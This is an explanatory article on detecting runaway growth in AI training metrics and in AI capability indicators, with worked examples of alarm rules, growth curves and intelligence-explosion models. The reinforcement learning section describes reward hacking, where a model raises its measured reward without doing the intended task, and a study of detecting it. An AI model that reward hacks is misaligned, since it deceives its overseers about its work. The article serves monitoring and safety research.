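# Detecting runaway growth in AI training metrics in real time

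## What is monitored and what an alarm means

Developers log numbers while an AI model trains and score the finished model on tests. Sometimes one of these numbers starts to grow through a feedback loop, in which a bad update enlarges the model's errors, the larger errors produce a worse update, and the model may soon become useless. Real-time detection of runaway growth means reading these numbers as they arrive and raising an alarm early enough for someone to act. The same statistical problem appears on a larger scale, where the concern is that AI systems may speed up the research that produces better ones.

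A training metric is a number that software logs during a training run, such as the size of the model's error. A capability indicator is a score that analysts track over time for what models can do, or for how much AI research AI systems carry out. Growth in either is runaway when it feeds on itself and moves increasingly far from a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. Runaway growth can be exponential, but it can also take other forms. A detector is a rule for deciding, after each new value in the series, whether to raise an alarm.

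The evidence is very uneven. The theory of detectors is mature. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys decades of results, including proofs that certain alarm rules are the best possible under stated assumptions. Watching for instability is also routine in large training runs. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, names three key signals: jumps in the model's error, the size of each correction to the model, and the overall size of the model's internal numbers.

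Detection of accelerating AI progress is much weaker, with some theory and few recorded scores. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how many observations an ideal observer needs to tell accelerating research from steady research. They add that their test is not an alarm for continual use and does not handle cases where the starting moment is unknown, and that real observers see only manuscripts, model releases and incomplete verification records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent assessment of the AI developer Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled and concluded that the public "has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal".

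### A training run, step by step

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining, the stage that uses most of the computing power, adjusts the weights in steps to improve these predictions. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) breaks the core of training into a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update.

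In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch, a sample of the training text. Batches can be very large. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the flagship of the six open models documented in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, or about 34 million tokens per step. The software then reduces the predictions to one number, the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means a typical probability of about 41 per cent for the right token.

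The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient norm is the gradient's overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The optimiser is the rule that converts the gradient into changes to the weights, usually with running averages of earlier gradients, and the learning rate sets how large those changes are.

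Runaway growth can begin when an update overshoots. The loss may rise, the next gradient may be larger than the last, and the next update may overshoot further. Engineers therefore often clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its norm exceeds a limit. On the K2-Horizon flagship the limit was 1.0, and clipping engaged on about 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5 per cent in the second.

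The software also periodically saves a checkpoint from which the run can resume. A checkpoint contains a copy of the weights, normally together with the optimiser's running averages. The K2 Team's checkpoints were 250 steps apart, and Donaghy and colleagues published one for every 100 steps. The spacing matters for monitoring because it determines the minimum amount of work lost when a run returns to a safe checkpoint.

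### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts turn out. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule for choosing what to do next. The reward is the score an attempt earns. During training of the flagship model in *K2-Horizon*, the policy acted in an environment such as a search engine, a programming sandbox or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the optimiser adjusted the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

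Many such runs also keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Trainers use the KL divergence to measure how far the policy's output distribution is from the reference model's. For each output the policy generates, they take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability, then average over outputs. Some recipes reduce the reward as this divergence grows, to stop the policy from drifting too far.

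Reward is awkward to monitor because it is supposed to rise. A climbing loss is bad news in pretraining, whereas a climbing reward may mean that the model is learning, or that it is reward hacking, raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. Engineers therefore watch other metrics next to it. One is token entropy, the spread of the policy's choices. Another is the training-inference discrepancy, the gap between the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating software compute for the same output. In an experiment with deliberately distorted training signals, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that this discrepancy had grown noticeably while token entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.)

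### Three timescales

The gradient norm is computed once per step, which in a large run means every few seconds. Only software can respond that quickly. The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm predicts a jump in the loss. They found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before the jump, and they suspect that even this may be the start of the jump itself.

Mean reward in a reinforcement learning run changes over hours to days. Reinforcement learning for the K2-Horizon flagship took 4.7 days, with separate models for several domains training in parallel. An engineer who checked the reward curves every morning would have had four or five chances to notice a problem. Pretraining can take far longer. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts a typical frontier run at weeks to months on thousands of processors.

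Capability indicators change over months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Four models held the record in the first seven months of that period: OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024), OpenAI's o1 (December), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (end of March 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (mid-April). The scores are also imprecise. The 90 per cent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, and at that rate the best score takes about four months to rise by the same amount.

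### Detection, dating and forecasting

Xie and colleagues distinguish online from offline change detection. In online detection, the analyst has to judge whether the behaviour has changed using only the data collected so far. Offline detection is easier because the analyst has the whole record and looks for when the behaviour changed. Much confusion about AI progress comes from treating the two as the same task.

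Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best index score to April 2024. It does so with at least nineteen months of hindsight, since its data include a model from November 2025. It also cites a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that a model can complete. Both indicators show an acceleration in 2024, but the dates differ by six months and the sizes by a factor of about two.

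Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several candidate curves to past data, compared how well each predicted held-back values, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four indicators. This does not show that anyone could have raised an alarm in April 2024, when the new trend had hardly any data points. The date itself is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous.

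A detector reports only that the latest values no longer fit the baseline. Forecasting extends a fitted curve beyond the data, which can give precise but absurd results. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### False alarms and detection delay

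The change point is the unknown moment at which normal behaviour ends. An alarm before it is a false alarm. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, so a longer one is better. The detection delay is the number of observations (or the time) between the change point and the alarm. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007), a paper on one classical alarm rule, describes how limiting false alarms too strictly makes a rule slow to detect a real change.

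A small invented series shows why. Suppose a metric normally hovers around 10, and ten successive values are

10, 11, 9, 12, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18, 26.

The change point is the sixth value. From there, the values exceed 10 by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, doubling each time. The simplest detector raises an alarm as soon as one value exceeds a threshold. The average run lengths below assume that normal values are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.

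| Threshold | Average run length | First alarm on this series | Detection delay | Excess over 10 at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | about 15 | 4th value (false alarm) | none to count | none to count |
| 13 | about 740 | 8th value | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | about 3.5 million | 9th value | 3 | 8 |

The fourth and seventh values are both 12, the fourth by chance and the seventh through growth, and no rule that looks at single values can tell them apart. A higher threshold avoids the false alarm by waiting until the growth is too large to mistake for noise. Because the excess doubles with each observation, raising the threshold from 13 to 15 delays the alarm by only one observation, but the excess is then twice as large.

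Subtler changes take much longer to detect. Xie and colleagues simulate a series whose average shifts after 500 observations by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. Their detector accumulates evidence over many values. With a threshold of 2, it raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112, well before the change. They point out that 60 observations take one second if the data arrive sixty times a second and two months if they arrive daily.

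The same conversion applies to false alarms. If the average run length is 740 observations, a monitor on a metric that arrives every ten seconds gives a false alarm about every two hours, and an engineer would soon learn to ignore it. For a capability index with a new record roughly every ten weeks, the average time between false alarms is well over a century. A capability monitor can therefore use a much lower threshold, and probably has to, because a delay of three observations is about seven months.

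Real training metrics do not follow the bell curve in the table either. The K2 Team flags a loss spike when the loss is more than five robust standard deviations above its recent median (robust meaning that a few extreme values barely affect the estimate). If the noise were independent and followed a bell curve, this would happen about once in 3.5 million steps. In the flagship's first phase, the 210,000 steps that led to the final model contained 83 spikes. The loss did jump each time, but many of the spikes were over within a few steps, so whether to call them false alarms depends on what the alarm is for.

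### What an alarm can prompt

The mildest response to an alarm is for an engineer to look at the run. *K2-Horizon* describes a monitor that reads the last 35 minutes of loss values every half hour and applies a loose test and a strict one. Under the loose test, it notifies the engineers if five consecutive values are above 0.95 and the largest is above 0.99. Under the strict test, ten consecutive values above 0.97, with the largest above 1.2, trigger a rollback to the last checkpoint before the trouble began.

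Other teams try something gentler first. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling language models, describes software that skips the update that caused a spike, puts the same data back into later batches and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. Some spikes need no intervention. *K2-V2* describes letting training continue through one narrow spike and rolling back after a cluster of wide ones.

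A rollback does not always work. Near step 199,555 of the flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. If that is the plain next-token loss, it is worse than uniform random guessing, which would score 12.4 on the flagship's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place, and further attempts mostly did the same. Only a return to step 196,000 got it past that point. The alarm did not show how far back to go or what caused the spike. If the replays used the same batches in the same order, the data alone cannot explain the spike, and the state of the weights must have played a part.

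An alarm shows that a metric has departed from its baseline, but sometimes the baseline is out of date. The flagship's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of its first phase and 1.10 at the start of its second, after the team had changed the mix of training data. The loose test's threshold of 0.95 lies between the two, so the test would treat ordinary steps of the second phase as suspect. The K2 Team notes that its thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts.

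Metrics taken closer to the internal workings of training can narrow down the cause of a problem. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* describes one run with a deliberately injected numerical fault, in which a measure of the weight updates left its baseline about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. Because this measure is taken near the point where the fault enters the model, an alarm on it also gives some indication of where to look.

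An alarm on a capability indicator leaves fewer options, because an industry cannot return to an earlier checkpoint. Analysts can check the scores for errors, and a developer can pause training or deployment while it investigates. The cause is also harder to establish. Epoch AI observes that the acceleration it dates to 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which could have sped up progress without any loop in which AI improves AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical study of when such a loop sustains itself, concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for one. In its model, feedback delays determine how soon the loop becomes visible, so a self-sustaining loop can already be running while the indicator looks normal.

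## Defining runaway growth before measuring it

The equation dA/dt = f(A) can describe the different curves that growth follows when it feeds on itself. Here A is the growing quantity, such as a model's error or an AI system's ability, and f(A) is how fast it grows when it is at level A. If f(A) is constant, A rises by the same amount every month and growth is linear. If f(A) is proportional to A, A rises by the same percentage every month and growth is exponential. If the percentage rate, f(A)/A, keeps rising without limit as A rises, growth is super-exponential.

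Singular growth goes further, since the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out which functions produce it. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at time t* if the integral converges, and never reaches it if the integral diverges. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to stay positive as A rises, because A cannot pass a level at which growth stops.

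The table works through three functions, each starting from A = 2 and using natural logarithms.

| f(A) | Time to reach level A | Time taken by the first four doublings | Value at time 3 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln(A/2) | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 40 | exponential |
| A log A | ln(ln A / ln 2) | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 | 1.1 million | super-exponential, not singular |
| A² | 1/2 − 1/A | 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | none (infinite at time 0.5) | singular |

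With f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take forever. With A log A, the doublings get shorter, but the nth takes about 1/n of a unit of time, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so infinitely many doublings still take forever. With A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into half a unit of time.

Super-exponential growth need not be singular, but the two coincide in the many economic models that allow only powers of A, so that f(A) = kAʳ, because every r above 1 gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, which is not quite right. Ord's table of growth rates includes f(A) = A(log A)², for which A reaches infinity in finite time along a curve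 that grows faster than any hyperbola.

Ord's most useful example for a monitor is a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure is about 310 times its starting value after a year. This growth is super-exponential but not singular, because each month multiplies the measure by a finite factor, so it remains finite after any finite number of months. (Ord writes the curve as e raised to the power 0.05t², which treats the monthly rates as continuous.) Rising growth rates give an analyst good reason to worry, but they are not enough to predict a date when the measure will become infinite.

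### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line and the A log A curve into an exponential. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. It is unclear which description, if either, is the correct one.

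If A has a singularity at t*, meaning that it passes every finite level before that date, then its logarithm also has a singularity at t*. Ord calls two measures similar when unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. One of two similar measures may grow super-exponentially while the other does not, but if either has a singularity, so does the other.

The measures stop agreeing when one of them has a ceiling. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures, which goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100 per cent. An infinite value means only that the machine has stopped failing. METR's time horizon is similar. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, defines it as the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord points out that an infinite horizon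 would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The model might still be bad at learning from a few examples, or at other things the test leaves out.

The arithmetic of long tasks shows how strong this effect is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and fails the task if it makes a single mistake. It completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of length ln(0.5)/ln(p). Suppose four successive models each improve by the same amount.

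| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 6.6 steps |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2.7% | 9.6 steps |
| 3 | 0.96 | 13.0% | 17 steps |
| 4 | 0.99 | 60.5% | 69 steps |

Across the four models, accuracy per step rises linearly. Success on the 50-step task rises from about 0.5 to about 60 per cent, multiplying by roughly five from each model to the next, so it looks exponential. Task length grows by 45 per cent, then 78 per cent, then about 300 per cent. If accuracy per step kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 1.00 a third of the way from the fourth model to the fifth, and task length would go to infinity at that point. A monitor tracking task length would therefore raise an alarm on these models, while one tracking accuracy per step would not.

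Real models do not fit the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple additions and found that accuracy fell as the series went on, partly because models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. The numbers in the table would therefore change, but a small gain in accuracy near 1.00 would still produce a large gain in task length.

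### Jumps that come from the metric

The same arithmetic was behind a dispute about emergent abilities, meaning skills that seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the suddenness came from the researchers' choice of metric. If an answer counts as correct only when every token is correct, a smooth improvement per token turns into an abrupt one per answer. When they scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models by how far they were from the right answer, instead of as right or wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two metrics that give no partial credit accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that earlier annotators had identified.

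They also blamed small tests. The first model in the table above succeeds on 0.5 per cent of its tasks, so a test with 100 tasks would record no successes about 60 per cent of the time, and the model would then seem to lack an ability it has in a weak form.

Later work accepts the mechanism but disputes how much it explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability assigned to the right option. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results formed separate clusters even on a continuous error score, so the all-or-nothing metric could not be the whole explanation for these models. *Emergent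 Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the abilities disappear. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps, because four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below its threshold for a jump.

A monitor can avoid most of this dispute by recording a continuous metric alongside the pass rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds across different metrics, test subsets and prompts, and the same rule makes sense for alarms. A jump that disappears on a smoother scale can still matter, because someone who needs all 50 steps done gets almost nothing from the first model in the table and a good deal from the fourth.

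### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Most real growth eventually runs into a limit. The standard model of this is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. Its percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), which is 99 per cent of k when A is 1 per cent of the ceiling and 90 per cent of k when A is 10 per cent of the ceiling. The slowdown is present from the start but is at first too small to measure.

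Suppose A starts at 1 and would double every month without a ceiling. After three months it would be 8.0 with no ceiling, 7.9 with a ceiling of 1,000 and 7.5 with a ceiling of 100. An analyst whose measurements are accurate to within 10 per cent could not tell these apart. After seven months the values would be 128, 114 and 56, so the ceiling of 100 would be obvious, but A would already have passed half of it.

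The dispute over METR's time horizon is partly about this. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to the data that METR had extended as an exponential, and it forecast a near-term plateau. An S-curve had the lowest error of the three shapes it tried, but it used a different fitting criterion from METR's, so the two fits are not directly comparable. More data from the same test may not settle the question because, as Ord notes, METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours and METR does not consider the test usable for estimating longer horizons. A curve that flattens near 16 hours could reflect a limit of the test rather than of the models.

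Super-exponential growth can also level off into an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues expect that friction usually slows hyperbolic growth in natural, finite systems long before the singularity, but they consider the point where this would happen in automated AI research unknown. While the monitor is in use, an S-curve with a distant ceiling can be just as dangerous as unlimited growth. Expecting growth to end eventually is therefore not a good enough reason to ignore an early alarm.

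### Generation time

The differential equations so far assume that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, each trip round a feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. For an AI developer, one trip might consist of designing a better training method, training a model with it and using that model to develop the next method. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that current training runs take up to three months or more. Within a training run, the loop from one bad update to the next takes one optimiser step.

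If each trip takes a fixed time, singular growth is impossible, because only finitely many trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. With f(A) = A², the continuous equation gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time, whereas fixed steps give doubly exponential growth, as f(A) = A log A does in continuous time.

A toy training run in which updates can overshoot shows how fast runaway growth can be. Let the loss be x⁴, where x is a single weight whose best value is 0, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The gradient is 4x³, so each update replaces x with x − 0.4x³. If x starts at 2.2, its size shrinks towards 0, but if it starts at 2.3, its size grows to 2.6, 4.2, 25, 6,500 and then 110 billion over five steps. Clipping the gradient at 1 would limit each update to 0.1, and x would move towards 0.

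A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Ord retells Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example of AI researchers who run on computers whose speed they double. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. With shrinking times like these, even a fixed gain per trip is enough to reach infinity. But if the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and no gain per trip, however large, can produce a singularity.

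The doubling time is a poor substitute for the generation time. If each trip around the loop multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every trip still takes three months. A falling doubling time therefore shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that the loop is getting shorter. Ord suggests that regulators might require AI developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

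Li and colleagues prove a related result for a specific model of AI research: any fixed delay above zero between a gain in AI capability and its effect on research rules out a singularity, however strong the feedback. The research workforce at any moment depends on what AI could do D months earlier, because a new system has to be trained and deployed before it can help. Past capability therefore fixes the workforce for the next D months, and a finite workforce produces finite progress in that time. The same argument applies to each later period of D months, so capability stays finite at every date.

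Growth is still alarmingly fast. With a three-month delay and the illustrative feedback strength Li and colleagues use, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Once growth settles into that pattern, a capability of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million in a little over 19 months. The proof also depends on where the delay appears in the equation. Li and colleagues do not claim that it covers a system with a second feedback channel that acts instantly.

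Some channels are much faster than a training run. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, and Ord mentions an AI system that rewrites the software around itself within seconds. Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. He thinks the generation time probably has a minimum. In that case, he says, growth would start as an exponential driven by human researchers, become super-exponential while automation shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential when the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off. A detection of super-exponential growth during the second phase would be correct, even though no singularity was coming.

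### What local measurements can establish

Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but data cover only the levels reached so far.

This is mathematically correct, and examples are easy to construct. If f(A) equals A² up to A = 1,000 and 1,000A above it, all the data below 1,000 fit a hyperbola, but there is no singularity. If f(A) instead equals A up to 1,000 and A²/1,000 above it, the data below 1,000 are exponential, but a singularity follows.

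Simple, smooth functions cause the same trouble. Analysts often measure the elasticity of f, the percentage by which f(A) rises when A rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity above 1 means that growth is accelerating, but not necessarily that it is singular, reaching infinity in finite time. For f(A) = A^1.1, the elasticity is always 1.10 and growth is singular. For f(A) = A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is higher when A is 1,000, at about 1.14, yet growth is not singular. Ord accepts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

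If we assume a functional form, we can judge whether growth is runaway, though not necessarily with confidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. In this model, progress accelerates permanently only if efficiency returns and capability returns both exceed 1. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If efficiency returns are too low, more automation spreads the same computers over more tasks. If capability returns are too low, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

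Tadepalli assumes that the elasticities in the model stay constant at every level of technology, which is the kind of assumption Ord has in mind. From recent data he estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, so even with the shape of the curve assumed, the data are too noisy to settle whether an explosion would occur. His equation also contains no delay, so every explosion in it is singular.

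Ord's claim only partly undermines monitoring, because growth can cause harm without becoming infinite. He notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in finite terms, as years of advances compressed into months or less. They also describe returns above 1 as speeding up progress only while they stay above 1. Local measurements can show, subject to noise, whether growth has outpaced its baseline over the last ten steps or the last six months.

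### A working definition

A metric is in runaway growth when its margin over a stated baseline, measured on a stated scale, keeps widening at or above a stated minimum rate, and a feedback loop drives the widening. To be usable, the definition can't depend on the metric going to infinity. A detector can check everything except the feedback loop, which someone has to investigate after the alarm. The table gives the scale, baseline, minimum rate and feedback loop for two cases, using invented minimum rates.

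| Choice | A training run | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | gradient norm | best score on Epoch AI's index |
| Scale | natural logarithm | published points |
| Baseline | median of recent steps with the same data mix and learning rate | 14 points a year |
| Smallest growth worth an alarm | 0.7 in five steps (a doubling of the norm) | a yearly rate 40 per cent above the baseline within six months, and still rising |

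The minimum growth rate in the definition depends on how quickly growth would do harm and how soon someone would notice it without an alarm. A morning check is enough to catch a gradient norm that doubles once a day, but one that doubles every five steps, at ten seconds per step, grows a thousandfold in under ten minutes.

Choosing a minimum is harder for AI progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, returns stayed at recently estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. If the pace followed the hyperbola that their equation implies, it would be 1.4 times its starting value after six months and 2.5 times after a year. An alarm set to go off when the pace doubled would do so ten months into the eighteen. A lower minimum would give an earlier warning, but the increase would be harder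 to distinguish from noise. If index points tracked the pace exactly, the best score would gain 8.3 points in the first six months instead of 7. That difference is 1.3 points, and the 90 per cent interval around a single model's score can be five points wide.

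## Sequential alarms when normal behaviour is known

Growth is easiest to tell from noise when the noise is fully understood. Suppose that while a run is healthy, a rescaled training metric follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each value is independent of the ones before. At an unknown step, the mean jumps to 1 and stays there. A single jump is simpler than runaway growth, but statisticians have solved this problem almost completely, so it shows how quickly the best possible detector can respond.

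### Evidence from a single value

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a value x points to a change. It is the probability density of x after the change divided by its density before. For a jump from 0 to 1, the ratio is e^(x − 0.5). A value of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely after the change as before, a value of 0.5 is equally likely before and after, and lower values are more likely before it. Because the values are independent, their ratios multiply and the logarithms add, so each value contributes x − 0.5 to a running total of evidence.

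This contribution averages −0.5 while the run is healthy and +0.5 after the change. The +0.5 is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. For a bell curve whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, this divergence equals θ²/2, so a shift half as large gives a quarter as much evidence per value.

In the 1940s Abraham Wald turned the running total into a test, the sequential probability ratio test. It starts from L = 0 and applies the update

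L ← L + x − 0.5

The sequential probability ratio test signals a shift when the log-likelihood ratio L rises to ln((1 − β)/α) and classes the series as normal when L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and β is the accepted chance of missing a real shift. If both are 1 per cent, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. The test then needs about ten values on average, compared with 22 for a fixed-sample test with the same error rates.

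Wald's test decides whether the whole series is normal or shifted, but a monitor must detect a shift that may begin after a long healthy period. If an analyst kept adding each new value's contribution to L, L would fall to about −50 over 100 healthy steps, and it would then take about 100 shifted values to bring it back to 0.

### Four alarm rules

Walter Shewhart's control chart, which he developed for factories in the 1920s, avoids the problem by using only the latest value. The usual version raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. For upward changes alone, the rule is

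alarm if x > 3

The threshold of 13 in the earlier invented series came from this rule, since that series had a mean of 10. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, among rules with the same average run length, this type is the most likely to raise the alarm on the first shifted value. If that value doesn't trigger the alarm, though, the rule discards it, and the next value has to exceed the threshold by itself.

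The exponentially weighted moving average keeps some of the past:

Z ← (1 − λ)Z + λx

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a value loses half its influence in about seven steps. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise in Z to √(λ/(2 − λ)), or about 0.23, but Z still approaches 1 after a lasting shift of 1.

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954. It is Wald's running total with a floor at zero:

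S ← max(0, S + x − 0.5)

Healthy values push S down, but only as far as its floor, so a long quiet period doesn't build up negative evidence that later growth must cancel before the alarm can sound. S is also the total evidence for a change since whichever starting point makes that total largest, so nobody has to know when the change happened.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed independently, adds up the evidence for every possible starting point instead of picking the strongest. It uses the likelihood ratio itself, not the logarithm:

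R ← (1 + R) × e^(x − 0.5)

The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began with the current value.

The table shows these updates for eight invented values, the first two normal and the other six shifted. The thresholds for Z, S and R each give an average run length of very roughly 940. The threshold for L is Wald's upper limit for error rates of 1 per cent.

| Value | x | Wald's L | Moving average Z | CUSUM S | Shiryaev–Roberts R |
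|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 33 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 3.8 | 113 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.48 | 3.5 | 84 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 5.4 | 571 |
| Threshold | 3 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 5 | 526 |

In the CUSUM column, the first value gives S = 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The second would give 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.9, so S returns to 0. S then rises, apart from one small drop, until the eighth value takes it to 3.5 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 5.4 and sets off the alarm. The moving average and Shiryaev–Roberts also raise alarms on the eighth value. Shewhart's rule raises none because no single value is above 3. Wald's total ends just below its threshold because it still includes the −0.9 from the two normal values.

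The alarm came on the sixth shifted value, which is a delay of 6 by the convention in published tables, where an alarm on the first shifted value has a delay of 1. The earlier invented example started the count at 0. This alarm was quicker than usual because the six shifted values happen to average 1.4 instead of 1.

### How long the rules take on average

The average run length and delay for Shewhart's rule can be calculated exactly. A normal value exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the average run length is 1/0.00135, or about 740. A shifted value exceeds 3 with probability 0.0228, so the average delay is about 44.

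For CUSUM most people use a formula that David Siegmund published in 1985. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts it mainly because it is simple. Let h be the threshold, let b = h + 1.166, and let Δ be the average amount that each value adds before the floor comes in. Then the average number of values before an alarm is about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

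The 1.166 corrects for S moving in jumps and usually overshooting. With h = 5 and healthy data, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938. After the change, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3. Standard quality-control tables, which use more exact calculations, give 931 and 10.4.

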